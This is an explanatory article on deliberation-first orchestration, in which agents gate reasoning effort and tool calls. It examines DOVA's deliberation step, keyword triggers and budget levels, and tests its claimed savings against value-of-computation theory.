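# Deliberation-first orchestration: how an AI agent decides whether to reason or use tools before it answers

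## What the gate decides and why it might save money

Deliberation-first orchestration is a way of building an AI agent so that it decides what a query needs before working on it. An agent here is a language model that can use outside programs, such as a search engine, to reach an answer. Some queries can be answered immediately, others require the model to reason or look something up first, and a few need a stronger, more expensive model. A *gate* is any mechanism that decides which of these a query needs, either once at the start or again between the agent's steps.

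*DOVA* (Shen and Shen, 2026) introduced the name "deliberation-first orchestration" for the design of a research assistant in which a language model considers whether it needs outside information before it calls any tool. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had already tried a crude gate, and the underlying rule, that thinking should continue only while it is worth the effort, comes from much earlier research on decision-making.

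### Tokens, reasoning and tools

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Providers charge by the token, so cost is usually measured in tokens. Suppose a user asks what year humans first landed on the Moon. In *direct mode*, the model writes "1969" at once, which takes a handful of tokens. In *reasoning mode*, it writes out intermediate steps before the answer, but these add almost nothing for a question this easy.

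Those steps cost money even when the user never sees them. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, a query can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which the company bills as output. In an example from a post on its developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer come to about 3,300 billed tokens, roughly nine-tenths of which are hidden reasoning.

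A harder query is to list every crewed space launch so far this year, with the number of days between the first Moon landing and each launch. A model whose training ended last year cannot have learned about these launches, and it could easily miscount days across half a century. It needs *tool calls*, which are requests to an outside program such as a search engine, calculator or code runner. The program's result then becomes part of the text that the model reads.

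The common pattern for this is the *ReAct loop*, from the work of Yao and colleagues. The model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the result, and repeats until it has an answer. In their question-answering experiments, the tool was a simple Wikipedia interface with three commands: fetch the opening sentences of a page, find the next sentence containing a given string, and finish. On the launch query, the model might write "I need this year's launches", search, and read a list of results, then write "now the day counts", run a short program, and read a column of numbers. That is a sensible use of tokens, but on the Moon question the same loop would have the agent search for a date that the model could have given straight away.

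### What a fixed policy wastes

The complaint that Shen and Shen make about existing agents is that reasoning to the same depth on every query wastes tokens on trivial ones and starves complex ones. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, give figures for both halves of the complaint. They tested models on a set of easy questions and on a set of hard puzzles and competition mathematics. Some of the models can run in either mode, which allows a clean comparison. These are the results for one of them, Qwen3-8B:

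| Mode | Easy set: accuracy | Easy set: reasoning tokens | Hard set: accuracy | Hard set: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 95.9% | 0 | 14.0% | 2,223 |
| Reasoning | 98.1% | 1,588 | 47.7% | 13,858 |

(Direct mode is not always terse. On the hard set the model still wrote some 2,200 tokens, because the working went into the answer itself.)

Always answering directly loses 34 points of accuracy on the hard set, while always reasoning uses about 1,600 tokens per easy question to gain two points. Whether those two points are worth the tokens depends on how serious a wrong answer would be, but for most uses they don't seem to be.

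If four queries in five resemble the easy set, always reasoning uses about 4,000 tokens per query on average. An oracle, meaning an imaginary gate given every outcome in advance, could switch reasoning off for the easy queries and save roughly 1,300 of those tokens, a little under a third. The saving can be smaller than the share of easy queries suggests because the hard queries use most of the tokens.

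There are two reasons to discount the contrast in the table. First, Aggarwal and colleagues picked their questions from the two extremes of difficulty, while ordinary traffic also includes questions in between. An easy question was included only if another model answered it correctly eight times out of eight, and a hard task only if a small model with reasoning beat a very large one without it by more than ten points. Second, the models tested date from 2025, and OpenAI describes its current models as already using fewer tokens on simpler tasks, so a gate added today would probably save less.

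### Overthinking, underthinking and tool overuse

*Overthinking* is reasoning that does not improve the answer or, as *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) puts it, improves it only marginally. The standard example comes from *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024). Asked for 2 plus 3, an early reasoning model reached the right answer after 39 tokens but kept going, producing 13 solutions and 901 tokens in all, including conversions to binary and Roman numerals.

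*Underthinking* is stopping before doing reasoning that would have improved the answer. Aggarwal and colleagues found direct-mode models that wrote that they would search systematically for the shortest path, then took the first plausible route. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the word differently, for a model that drops a promising line of reasoning too early and switches to others. In the paper's example, the model had a workable approach within 411 tokens, abandoned it, and ended with a wrong answer after 7,681. (Other language models judged which approaches were workable, and they were right a little over 80% of the time in a check.) In this second sense, a long answer can still underthink, so a gate that only grants more tokens would not fix the problem.

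*Tool overuse* is calling a tool when the model could have answered correctly without it, such as searching the web for the year of the Moon landing. *SMART* (2025) measures this by offering a model tools on the questions it answers correctly without them, then calculating the share on which it calls at least one.

Whether a tool call counts as overuse depends on the question, the model, and how reliably the model must be able to answer without the tool. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) counts a tool as unnecessary only if the model is right in all ten runs without it. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) class a problem as simple if the model gets it right at least half the time. If a model answers a question correctly six times in ten without a tool, a tool call is overuse by the looser standard but necessary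 by the stricter one. This makes overuse rates from different papers hard to compare.

An unneeded tool call can lower accuracy as well as cost money. On grade-school mathematics, Zeng and colleagues found that access to tools lowered the average accuracy of six frontier models from 93.2% to 86.4% on simple problems and raised it from 16.4% to 46.0% on complex ones. Part of each change is probably an artefact of how they sorted the problems. They used scores without tools both to sort the problems and as the baseline, so scores that were high or low by luck would tend to move back toward the average on a second run, even if the tools had no effect. The rise on complex problems looks too large for this to explain, but it is less certain that tools caused the fall on simple ones.

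### Four places for a gate

A gate can sit between models, inside one model, before a tool call, or between the steps of a long run. One system can have gates in all four places, and the launch query would pass through them roughly in that order.

The gate can choose which model gets the query. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes two designs. A *router* looks at the query and picks a model once. A *cascade* tries a cheap model first and passes the query to a stronger one if the answer looks doubtful. A router might send the launch query to a strong model because it contains several requests. A cascade would check the cheap model's list first and escalate if, say, half the dates were missing.

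Within the chosen model, the gate decides whether to reason and how much. The amount is called *reasoning effort*. Developers can set it themselves. OpenAI offers levels from "none" to "max", but its GPT-6.2 models reject "none", so developers can reduce reasoning in those models but not turn it off. The model can also decide for each request, as Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes for Claude, and ChatGPT has offered its users automatic switching. The launch query should get a moderate amount of reasoning, mostly to plan the work.

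Before a tool call, the gate decides whether the model needs outside help for that piece of information. In the launch query, the model needs a search for the list of this year's launches but not for the date of the Moon landing.

The last place where the gate decides is between steps. Once the search results arrive, the agent can search again to confirm them, reason about a conflict between two sources, run the date calculation, or stop. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* that an agent may make dozens of such decisions in a session, so small amounts of waste add up. Mistakes can also carry forward. If the agent stops searching while a launch is missing from its list, later calculations will omit that launch even if the arithmetic is correct.

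### How a gate reaches its decision

Some gates prompt a language model to write out what the query needs, and the system then acts on the reply. This *deliberation step* gives "deliberation-first" orchestration its name. It needs no training, and people can read the reply to see why the agent acted as it did. But it uses tokens on every query, including those where the gate was meant to save them. For the Moon question, a sentence explaining that no search is necessary is longer than the answer.

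Other gates use a score, such as the one in *ReAct*, which samples several reasoned answers to the same question and switches to the tool-using loop if the most common answer accounts for fewer than half of them. On a set of multi-step factual questions, this method scored 34.2%, against 33.4% for taking the majority answer and 27.4% for the loop alone. On a fact-checking set, the scores were 64.6%, 60.4% and 60.9%, respectively. The gate was meant to raise accuracy, and the repeated sampling adds to the cost.

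A score that takes less compute comes from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading the query. Sun and colleagues trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to predict from these activations whether a task needs a tool. Across six open-weight models, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.96. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random task that needs a tool above a random task that does not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The whole procedure added less than a millisecond. Customers of a commercial model generally cannot see its activations, so they cannot use this method.

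Training can also build the gate into the model, so that it needs no separate judgement or score. *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives correct answers a bonus during training. The bonus is largest when the model answers directly and shrinks as the reasoning grows longer, and it shrinks faster on problems that a reference model finds easy. Most of the expense comes before deployment. A built-in gate is harder to inspect, and it may not generalize to queries unlike the training problems, which here were competition mathematics.

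### Cost, accuracy and confidence

A gate may save tokens, money, waiting time or outside calls, but saving one does not always save the others. A search request is only a few tokens long, yet it may add a fee and a delay, and the pages it returns are billed as input. Sampling twenty answers in parallel costs about twenty times as much as sampling one but takes little longer. An output cap is meant to limit spending, but OpenAI warns that a model can reach the cap while still reasoning, in which case the customer pays and receives no visible answer.

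Gating can even raise the bill. Providers discount input they have recently processed and stored, and most of the input in a long conversation repeats. Anthropic notes that changing the effort level between requests invalidates the stored input, and recommends choosing one level per conversation. A gate that adjusted effort at every turn could reduce reasoning tokens but lose the discount on the repeated input.

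Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, so measuring it requires correct answers to compare against. This is straightforward for a date or a sum, but for open-ended questions researchers often use a second language model as judge. Scoring rules also differ. Shim and colleagues report Pass@3, which credits a problem if any of three attempts succeeds, so their figure will be higher than single-attempt accuracy.

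A gate has to act before anyone knows whether the answer will be right, so it relies on *confidence*, an estimate of how good the answer is or will be. That estimate can be high for reasons unrelated to correctness. The confidence formula in *DOVA* combines a response's length, the absence of certain phrases, its format and its word overlap with the question. A paragraph would therefore score the same whether it dated the Moon landing to 1968 or, correctly, to 1969.

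Models' own tool use is also an unreliable guide to whether they need a tool. Zeng and colleagues sampled 1,024 tool-free answers per problem to estimate what each model could do unaided. Where Qwen3-8B was right more than 90% of the time, it still averaged 2.2 tool calls per problem. Where it was right less than 20% of the time, it often made no call at all, and the same was true of Gemini 3. They attribute the missing calls to hallucination, with the model treating a wrong answer as settled. That is an inference from behavior, and a model might skip a tool for other reasons. Agreement between sampled answers may be a better signal, because answers generally varied more on the problems a model could not solve. A gate that measured agreement, as the one in *ReAct* does, might catch some of these cases, although in practice it would have only a handful of samples.

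## The DOVA system: a deliberation step before any tool call

DOVA (Deep Orchestrated Versatile Agent) is an open-source research assistant that searches the web, scientific papers and code repositories and writes up what it finds. Shen and Shen described it in March 2026. Their paper is the fullest written example of deliberation-first orchestration, with pseudocode for the deliberation gate and its reasoning budgets. In the published code, the gate is part of the ThinkingOrchestrator, which users switch on with a command-line option, so anyone could run the same questions with and without it.

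The gate's choice can greatly affect token use, because the deliberation layer also picks how many agents work on the query. Shen and Shen put token use at about 2,000 per query in the lowest mode, a single agent without tools, and about 65,000 in the highest, where several agents share notes and refine a joint answer.

### Algorithm 2, line by line

Suppose a user has been discussing the Moon landings with DOVA and then asks for every crewed launch so far this year, with the days since the first landing. Algorithm 2, the gate, handles the request as follows:

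1. It looks up the user's expertise in a stored profile. A spaceflight engineer and a schoolchild may need different answers to the same request.
2. It retrieves the entities it already knows about, such as Apollo 11.
3. It adds the last six turns of the conversation.
4. It lists the tools available.
5. It gives all this to a language model, which writes out what the user needs and whether that requires a tool. This is the deliberation step.
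6. It checks the query for mandatory triggers, such as the word "latest" or a recent year. A match sends the query to the tools even if the model has just decided against them.

If the model sees no need for a tool and no trigger matches, DOVA answers directly.

The context in the first four steps is the main strength of the design. Imagine that the user follows up with "And the uncrewed ones?" Read alone, those 22 characters give no hint that a search is needed, but anyone who has seen the previous turns can tell. The reverse also happens. If the agent fetched the launch list two turns ago and the user now wants it sorted by country, the data is already in the conversation and another search would be waste. (Six turns is a short memory, though. Once the list drops out of the window, the agent may well search for it again.)

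When DOVA skips a search it needed, a developer can also read the deliberation to see whether the model overrated its own knowledge or misread the request, two errors that need different fixes. The written reason may not be what determined the model's choice, but it gives the developer more information than a score alone. Shen and Shen did not test how often the written judgement is right, although other researchers have tested similar judgements.

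The same instructions will probably lead different models to make different decisions about when to use tools. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 user prompts to several models and swapped the written instructions on when to search between three OpenAI models. With its own instructions, o4-mini searched on 634 prompts. With the instructions for GPT-5.3-chat, which searches much less often, it searched on 478. GPT-5.3-chat searched on only 169 prompts even with o4-mini's instructions. The instructions changed how often each model searched, but large differences between the models remained. Anyone who adopts Algorithm 2 therefore has to test it again after changing the underlying model.

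### The keyword override

The mandatory triggers can force a tool call but never forbid one, which makes sense if the main worry is a model that confidently gives outdated answers. This leads to some tool overuse. The order of the steps is odd, however, because DOVA checks for triggers only after it has deliberated. Checking first would take almost no compute and could avoid the model call on every query that matches, unless the system also relies on the deliberation to choose the tool and the search terms.

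In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested a trigger pattern much like DOVA's, which looks for a year from 2024 to 2029 or words such as "recent", "latest" and "today". They built a set of 200 questions about news from after the models' training and 200 general-knowledge questions that need no search. The pattern matched 117 of the news questions (58%) and one of the general ones.

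Used alone to decide when to search, the pattern would catch over half of the needed searches with very few false alarms. It would probably do worse on both counts with real users, because it included "November", the month in which all the news articles appeared, and the general questions were deliberately timeless. For example, "Was 2024 a leap year?" would trigger an unnecessary search because it contains a recent year. The pattern would also miss "Who is the prime minister of Japan?", which contains no trigger but may well need a search. It could even miss the launch request, because "so far this year" includes neither "latest" nor a number.

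DOVA's triggers supplement the model's own judgement, so they only matter when the model would have skipped a needed search. The same experiment gives a rough estimate of how often that happens. Given a search tool, GPT-5 mini skipped the search on 17 of the 200 news questions, and only two of those contained a trigger. Grok 4 Fast skipped 20, and only one contained a trigger. Forcing a search on every trigger would have fixed almost nothing for these two models, because they already respond to the same words. Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 news questions, and the same rule would have raised that to about 110. It correctly answered 38 of the 39 questions it did look up, so the extra searches would probably have helped.

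The override thus seems to be a safeguard for models that rarely search. The estimate is rough because each model answered each question only once and the prompts differed. Mistral Small, unlike GPT-5 mini, was instructed to search only for current or obscure information.

### Six reasoning budgets

A second gate in DOVA, Algorithm 4, sets how much the model may reason. It has six levels, and the type of task determines where a query starts:

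| Level | Tasks that start here | Budget in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Off | | 0 |
| Minimal | Classifying | 1,024 |
| Low | Summarizing | 4,096 |
| Medium | Writing code | 16,384 |
| High | Reasoning and research | 32,768 |
| Extra high | | 65,536 |

Algorithm 4 then adjusts the level based on complexity hints and query length, lowering it by one for queries of fewer than 50 characters.

One example is the request "Prove Fermat's last theorem for cubes." Proving that no two positive whole cubes add up to a third takes several textbook pages. As a reasoning task, the request starts at the high level, with 32,768 tokens. But because it is only 38 characters long, it drops to medium and loses half its budget unless a complexity hint offsets the drop. The earlier question "What year did humans first land on the Moon?" has 44 characters and also drops a level, which is fine. If the user adds a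 polite sentence or two, it passes 50 characters and keeps its full level, even though it is no harder.

### Query length as a sign of difficulty

*vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes model-selection software that, like DOVA, has keyword and length rules. Suggested uses of the length rules include sending short queries to fast models and long inputs to models that can accept them. The second use is sound because length determines whether the text fits, but length is a much weaker guide to difficulty.

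Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, compared question length with linear probes as predictors of difficulty. They used about 4,000 competition mathematics problems with difficulty ratings based on the results of the students who sat them. The rank correlation between length and difficulty was 0.15, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The probes reached between 0.83 and 0.87. Length was slightly better at predicting how often a given model would succeed than at predicting difficulty, with correlations from 0.19 to 0.30, but this was still below the probes' 0.40 to 0.64.

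They also tested whether length could separate the problems a model would solve from those it would not. Across three sets of mathematics problems, the AUROC for length ranged from 0.46 to 0.73 and was below the probe's in all but one comparison. The lowest score, 0.46, is slightly worse than guessing and came from the strongest model at its highest reasoning level. These tests covered only mathematics, where a hard problem often takes one line to state. Ordinary traffic includes greetings and thanks, so short messages may be easier on average there, and the length rule could do better than it did on these problems.

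The length of the *answer* is more informative. Wang, White and colleagues (2026) found in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* that queries with longer answers tended to be harder, but a gate that acts before the answer exists can only estimate that length.

Surface features can still be useful for choosing a model. *Routing Without Embeddings* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 128 text patterns, which detect features such as punctuation, capital letters and formal notation, to predict which of several models would answer a query best. The chosen models scored an average of 76.43% over four benchmarks. Choosing with the best of the neural text encoders tested, which need far more compute, gave 76.41%, and always using the best single model gave 73.50%.

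So the surface of a query does carry useful information. Unlike DOVA, Lu and colleagues' predictor was trained on records of how each model had scored, and it combined many weak clues. With a single pattern, its accuracy was about 73.5%, no better than always picking the best model. DOVA's 50-character rule is one weak clue with a weight set by hand, and training on past results could show whether it should have any weight.

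### What Proposition 5.1 leaves out

Shen and Shen's formal argument for the deliberation step is Proposition 5.1, which describes how the step reduces tool calls. If an agent without the gate makes *k* tool calls per query on average, and the gate lets it answer a share *p* of typical queries directly, the expected number of calls falls from *k* to (1 − *p*)*k*. With two calls per query and 40% of queries answered directly, the average falls from 2 to 1.2.

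That is true, but it would be just as true of a gate that picked 40% of queries at random. Fewer tool calls are only a benefit if the gate skips the right ones and costs less than it saves. The proposition leaves out both the cost of the deliberation call, which DOVA pays on every query, and the cost of answering directly when a tool was needed. A fuller account of the net saving per query would be

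$$\text{net saving} = p\,t - d - w\,L$$

where *t* is the average cost of the tool use avoided on a query answered directly, *d* is the cost of the deliberation, *w* is the share of all queries that the gate wrongly answers directly, and *L* is the average loss from such a mistake.

Some invented but plausible prices show how much the missing terms matter. Suppose the tool calls for a query cost 3 cents, including the pages they return, and deliberation costs half a cent. A gate that answers 40% of queries directly saves an average of 1.2 cents per query on tools and spends 0.5 on deliberation, for a net saving of 0.7 cents. If 2% of all queries get a wrong answer because the gate skipped a search, that saving is wiped out once each wrong answer costs the user more than 35 cents. A wrong answer to a casual question may cost less than that, but 35 cents seems far too low for a research assistant,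 whose users may build on what it reports.

The loss *L* is not always positive, because a search does not always improve the answer. Amani and colleagues had a language model score responses for factual accuracy on a scale up to 5. On the prompts where GPT-5.3-chat chose to search, the search raised its average from 2.81 to 3.50. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on 825 of the 1,000 prompts, and on those it averaged 3.41 with search disabled and 3.29 with search. For a model like that, skipping some searches might not reduce accuracy. This depends on the model and its search tool, and the proposition has no term for either.

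### An ablation without experiments

An ablation normally means taking one component out of a system and running the system again to see what gets worse. Shen and Shen present a table in this form. These are the rows that bear on the gate and the budgets:

| Configuration | Confidence | Token efficiency | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.82 | 0.71 | 12.4 s |
| Without deliberation | 0.77 | 0.52 | 14.8 s |
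| Fixed medium budget | 0.79 | 0.48 | 11.8 s |
| Single model, no agents | 0.52 | 0.85 | 1.8 s |

On these figures, the deliberation step saves more time than it takes. Removing it makes a query take 2.4 seconds (about 19%) longer, cuts token efficiency by roughly a quarter, and lowers confidence by 0.05.

However, these values are estimates, though figures as precise as 14.8 seconds can look like measurements. Shen and Shen label them "expected relative performance based on architectural analysis" and list evaluation on standard benchmarks as future work. The table cannot count as evidence that the design works, because it assumes that deliberation saves time, which is what an ablation should test.

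Two of the columns would need careful interpretation even if someone measured them. DOVA's confidence score depends on features such as length and format, so a drop of 0.05 need not mean more wrong answers. The single model with no agents has the best token efficiency in the table but also the lowest confidence, so high token efficiency is not a sign of a good system.

A real test would not be hard to set up, since the code can already run with or without the ThinkingOrchestrator. It would need a set of questions with known answers, some of which require a search, and a count of all tokens, including those used for deliberation.

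### Checking the 40 to 60% saving

DOVA's best-known figure is a 40 to 60% saving from choosing the reasoning level by task. Shen and Shen's summary describes this as a cut in inference cost on simple tasks, while their analysis describes it as the total token saving on a realistic workload in which 40 to 60% of queries are simple. If anything, the summary understates the saving on simple tasks under their own token budgets, since the minimal level is 94% below a fixed 16,384 tokens and the low level is 75% below.

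The second form matters for a bill, but the budgets support it only in some cases. Suppose half the queries are simple, split evenly between classification and summarization. Their average budget is (1,024 + 4,096) / 2 = 2,560 tokens. If the other half is code generation, which stays at 16,384, the overall average is 9,472, or 42% below the fixed budget. If the other half is reasoning or research, at 32,768 tokens each, the average is 17,664, or 8% above it.

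The same calculation for other mixes, as a change from the fixed budget:

| Share of simple queries | Rest is code | Rest is half code, half reasoning or research | Rest is reasoning or research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −34% | −4% | +26% |
| 50% | −42% | −17% | +8% |
| 60% | −51% | −31% | −11% |

Only two of the nine cases fall between 40 and 60%, and neither includes any reasoning or research queries, which is unusual for a research assistant's workload. If all the other queries are reasoning or research, simple queries have to make up about 54% of the total to match the fixed budget. Shen and Shen's five example tasks, weighted equally, use 6% more than that budget.

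The DOVA paper acknowledges that the scheme uses more tokens on hard tasks by design. That may be the right policy if the extra tokens produce better answers, but the 40 to 60% figure measures only cost savings, not answer quality.

The mistake seems to be treating a share of queries as a share of tokens. The total saving can be as large as the share of simple queries only if those queries become free and no others become more expensive. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) describes the same mistake in choosing between models. Sending only 2% of requests to a model that costs 25 times as much as the cheaper one looks like a 17-fold saving over using the expensive model for everything. If each of those requests uses 100 times as many tokens as each of the others, the saving is less than 1.5-fold.

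The whole calculation, including the table above, has a further problem because the budgets are ceilings, not counts of tokens used. Anthropic, whose models DOVA uses in its example configuration, defines a thinking budget as the maximum the model may use and notes that Claude may not use all of it, especially above 32,000 tokens. DOVA's top two levels are both in that range. Lowering a ceiling also saves nothing on a query that would have stayed under the new one. In the tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, Qwen3-8B used an average of 1,588 reasoning tokens on easy questions. Lowering its limit from 16,384 to 4,096 would leave most such answers unchanged, but the calculation would count it as a 75% saving. The 8% increase may not be real either, for the same reason. Measuring what the scheme saves would require counting the tokens actually used.

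According to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models return an error when a request sets a fixed thinking-token budget like these, and developers should instead let the model adapt its own reasoning and set an effort level. Algorithm 4 could still choose among its levels for those models, but it would have to send an effort setting, which doesn't specify a fixed number of tokens.

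## When deciding whether to think is worth its cost

DOVA sets its reasoning budgets by the type of task and the length of the query, neither of which measures how much reasoning would improve the answer. Researchers have worked on that question since the 1960s, often for game-playing programs, because a chess program has to stop searching at some point and move. Their work leads to a simple test for gates, which even a gate that chooses well can fail if it takes too much computation to run.

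### The value of computation

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to Ronald Howard's 1966 theory of the value of information. In that theory, information is worth the amount it improves a decision on average. A weather forecast is useful to a farmer deciding when to harvest only if it could change the day the farmer chooses. In 1968 J. E. Matheson applied the same reasoning to computation, and I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control the search in a chess program.

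Good later distinguished a perfectly rational agent, which always takes the best action, from one that also accounts for the effort of finding it. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* quotes his definition of the second kind, "type II" rationality, as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs."

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the idea its standard form in 1991. As De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) write it in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, the value of a computation *c*, for an agent with beliefs *b*, is

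$$\text{VOC}(c,b) = \mathbb{E}_{b'}\Big[\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[U(a') \mid b']\Big] - \max_{a} \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid b] - \text{cost}(c)$$

*U* is how good an action turns out to be, and *b′* is what the agent will believe after the computation. The first term is the expected value of the best action after thinking, and the second is the value of the best action now. The agent should do the computation with the highest value, and act as soon as no computation has a positive value.

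Thinking is useful only if it might change what the agent does. Suppose a model has 80% confidence in its first answer. In one case out of ten, reasoning will prove that answer wrong and find the right one. In the other nine, it will leave the answer unchanged and raise the model's confidence to about 89%. Average accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, entirely because of the one case in ten where the answer changes. The extra confidence in the other nine is useful only if it affects another decision, such as leading the model to answer a query it would otherwise have passed to a person.

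### The rule for one query

For a language model choosing between answering directly and reasoning first, the formula reduces to a short rule. Reason only if

$$g \times V > k$$

where *g* is the expected gain in accuracy, *V* is how much more a right answer is worth than a wrong one, and *k* is the added cost of reasoning.

A hypothetical model is right 80% of the time when it answers directly, using 1 unit of compute per query, and 90% of the time when it reasons first, using 10 units. These numbers are close to real ones. With four easy queries for every hard one, the Qwen3-8B results from Aggarwal and colleagues average about 80% accuracy with about 450 tokens per query in direct mode, and 88% with about 4,000 in reasoning mode.

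Reasoning on every query raises accuracy by 0.10 and adds 9 times the cost of a direct answer, so it is worthwhile if a right answer is worth more than 90 times that cost. If a direct answer costs a hundredth of a cent, the threshold is 0.9 cents, which most users would presumably pay. A right label may well be worth less than that to a program that labels millions of social media posts.

Reasoning also takes time. Eric Horvitz worked on this problem in the 1980s, and his page for *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* lists a 1988 paper on ideal decisions about computation in urgent situations and under certain or uncertain deadlines. In the example, suppose that waiting for the reasoned answer makes a right answer worth 12% less. The expected value of reasoning is then 90% of 0.88, or about 0.79, which is below the 0.80 from answering at once, so answering at once is better even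 if the tokens are free.

The rule depends on how much reasoning would improve the answer, which can be very little even when the direct answer is likely to be wrong. A model asked who won an election held after its training ended will probably be wrong, but hours of reasoning won't help without a search. A gate based only on confidence would trigger that reasoning anyway.

### The break-even condition for a gate

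A gate tries to apply the rule query by query, and it has its own cost and makes its own mistakes. Assume for now that reasoning never spoils an answer that was right without it. Then reasoning fixes 10 answers in every 100, and the other 10 wrong ones stay wrong. Let

- *h* be the share of all queries that reasoning would fix (here 0.10),
- *r* be the share of those fixable queries that the gate sends to reasoning,
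- *s* be the share of all queries that it sends to reasoning,
- *d* be the cost of running the gate on one query (here 0.5).

Accuracy with the gate is 0.80 + *hr*, and the cost per query is 1 + *ks* + *d*. The gate beats always answering directly if the extra right answers are worth more than the extra cost:

$$V h r > k s + d$$

It beats always reasoning if it saves more than the right answers it loses are worth:

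$$k(1-s) - d > V h (1-r)$$

A perfect gate, in the sense of one that knows which direct answers would be wrong, sends exactly those 20% to reasoning. It keeps the full 90% accuracy at a cost of 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.3, a third of the cost of always reasoning. (Half of its reasoning is still wasted on queries that stay wrong. If it also knew which ones those were, the cost would fall to 2.4.)

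Now suppose the gate has no skill and picks its 20% of queries at random. It catches a fifth of the fixable queries, so accuracy is 82% at the same cost of 3.3. That is two points better than direct answers at a third of the cost of full reasoning, but a developer could do better without the gate. Putting the gate's 0.5 toward reasoning and choosing queries at random would cover 25.6% of queries at the same total cost and give 82.6% accuracy.

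| Policy | Queries reasoned | Accuracy | Cost per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always direct | 0% | 80% | 1 |
| Always reason | 100% | 90% | 10 |
| Perfect gate | 20% | 90% | 3.3 |
| Gate that catches 60% of fixable queries | 20% | 86% | 3.3 |
| Gate that picks at random | 20% | 82% | 3.3 |
| Random mixing without a gate | 25.6% | 82.6% | 3.3 |

In general, a gate beats random mixing at equal cost if

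$$r > s + \frac{d}{k}$$

The share of fixable queries the gate catches must exceed the share of all queries it sends to reasoning by at least *d*/*k*, the gate's cost divided by the cost of reasoning. In the example, *d*/*k* is 0.056, so a gate that sends 20% of queries to reasoning needs to catch only 25.6% of the fixable ones.

The share of fixable queries that the gate must catch rises quickly with the gate's cost, though. A deliberation step that costs 3 must catch more than 53% of them. If it catches half while sending only a fifth of all queries, it identifies fixable queries clearly better than chance, yet it reaches 85.0% at a total cost of 5.8, where random mixing would reach 85.3%. The required share also rises when reasoning costs less. If reasoning added only 1 to the cost of an answer, the original gate would have to catch over 70% of the fixable queries.

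### What to compare a gate with

Random mixing is the right comparison when the budget is fixed or nobody knows what a right answer is worth. If the value is known, the gate should also beat both fixed settings, which are always answering directly and always reasoning. The gate in the table that catches 60% beats both when a right answer is worth between about 38 and 168 times the cost of a direct answer. Below that range, always answering directly is best, and above it, always reasoning is best. The gate that picks at random has no such range, because its net value is an average of the two fixed settings' net values and so can never be higher than both.

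Models often have more than two reasoning settings, and this can change the result. Suppose a medium setting is right 88% of the time at a cost of 4. Randomly mixing direct answers with medium reasoning would then give 86.1% accuracy at a cost of 3.3, slightly better than the 60% gate. If a report compared that gate only with the highest reasoning setting, readers would see that it cuts the cost by two-thirds but loses four points of accuracy, and they could easily miss that random mixing does as well.

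To measure *r*, an evaluator also has to run the model in both modes on every test query, because the gate's log contains only the direct answer or the reasoned one for each query. It is better to run each mode several times, since a model may get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next.

The same problem arises with tools. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) apply Howard's idea to an agent that answers questions about images and can call tools, such as programs that read text or find objects in the images. They define the value of a proposed call as the chance that the final answer is right if the agent makes the call, minus the chance if it skips it. The agent can only do one or the other in any run, so they cannot observe this value. Instead, they train their gate on a substitute, which counts a call as worth making if it turned the agent's provisional answer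 from wrong to right and the final answer was also right. They acknowledge that this may miss calls that only help later.

### When thinking spoils a right answer

The assumption that extra work never spoils a right answer is badly wrong for the agent Liu and colleagues tested. They asked it for its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. The answer went from wrong to right in 11.8% of cases and from right to wrong in 9.9%, although some of these changes may have had little to do with what the tool returned.

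Reasoning can do harm too, as these tool calls did. Suppose that in the worked example it fixes 13 answers in every 100 and spoils 3. Always reasoning still gives 90%, and the figures for random selection don't change, because they depend only on the net gain. The perfect gate rises to 93%, above always reasoning, because it leaves the right answers alone.

So a gate can sometimes reduce cost and also be more accurate than reasoning on every query. Sending a query to reasoning needlessly wastes 9 units of cost, and when reasoning can spoil answers, some of those needless referrals also produce a wrong answer.

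### Who decides whether to decide?

Deciding whether to think also takes computation. An agent that strictly followed the rule of thinking only when it is worthwhile would first have to work out whether applying the rule was worthwhile, and before that whether working *that* out was worthwhile, and so on without end. Even one level can be too much, because, as Russell and Subramanian point out, finding the best sequence of computations is often harder than solving the original problem. To determine for certain whether reasoning would fix an answer, a gate would usually have to do the reasoning.

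Their solution is to look for the best program the machine can run, judged over all the situations it will meet, instead of the best deliberation for each decision. They call this bounded optimality, a term Horvitz had used in 1987. The designer chooses the program once, and the agent just runs it. The best available program may still make a poor choice on a particular query.

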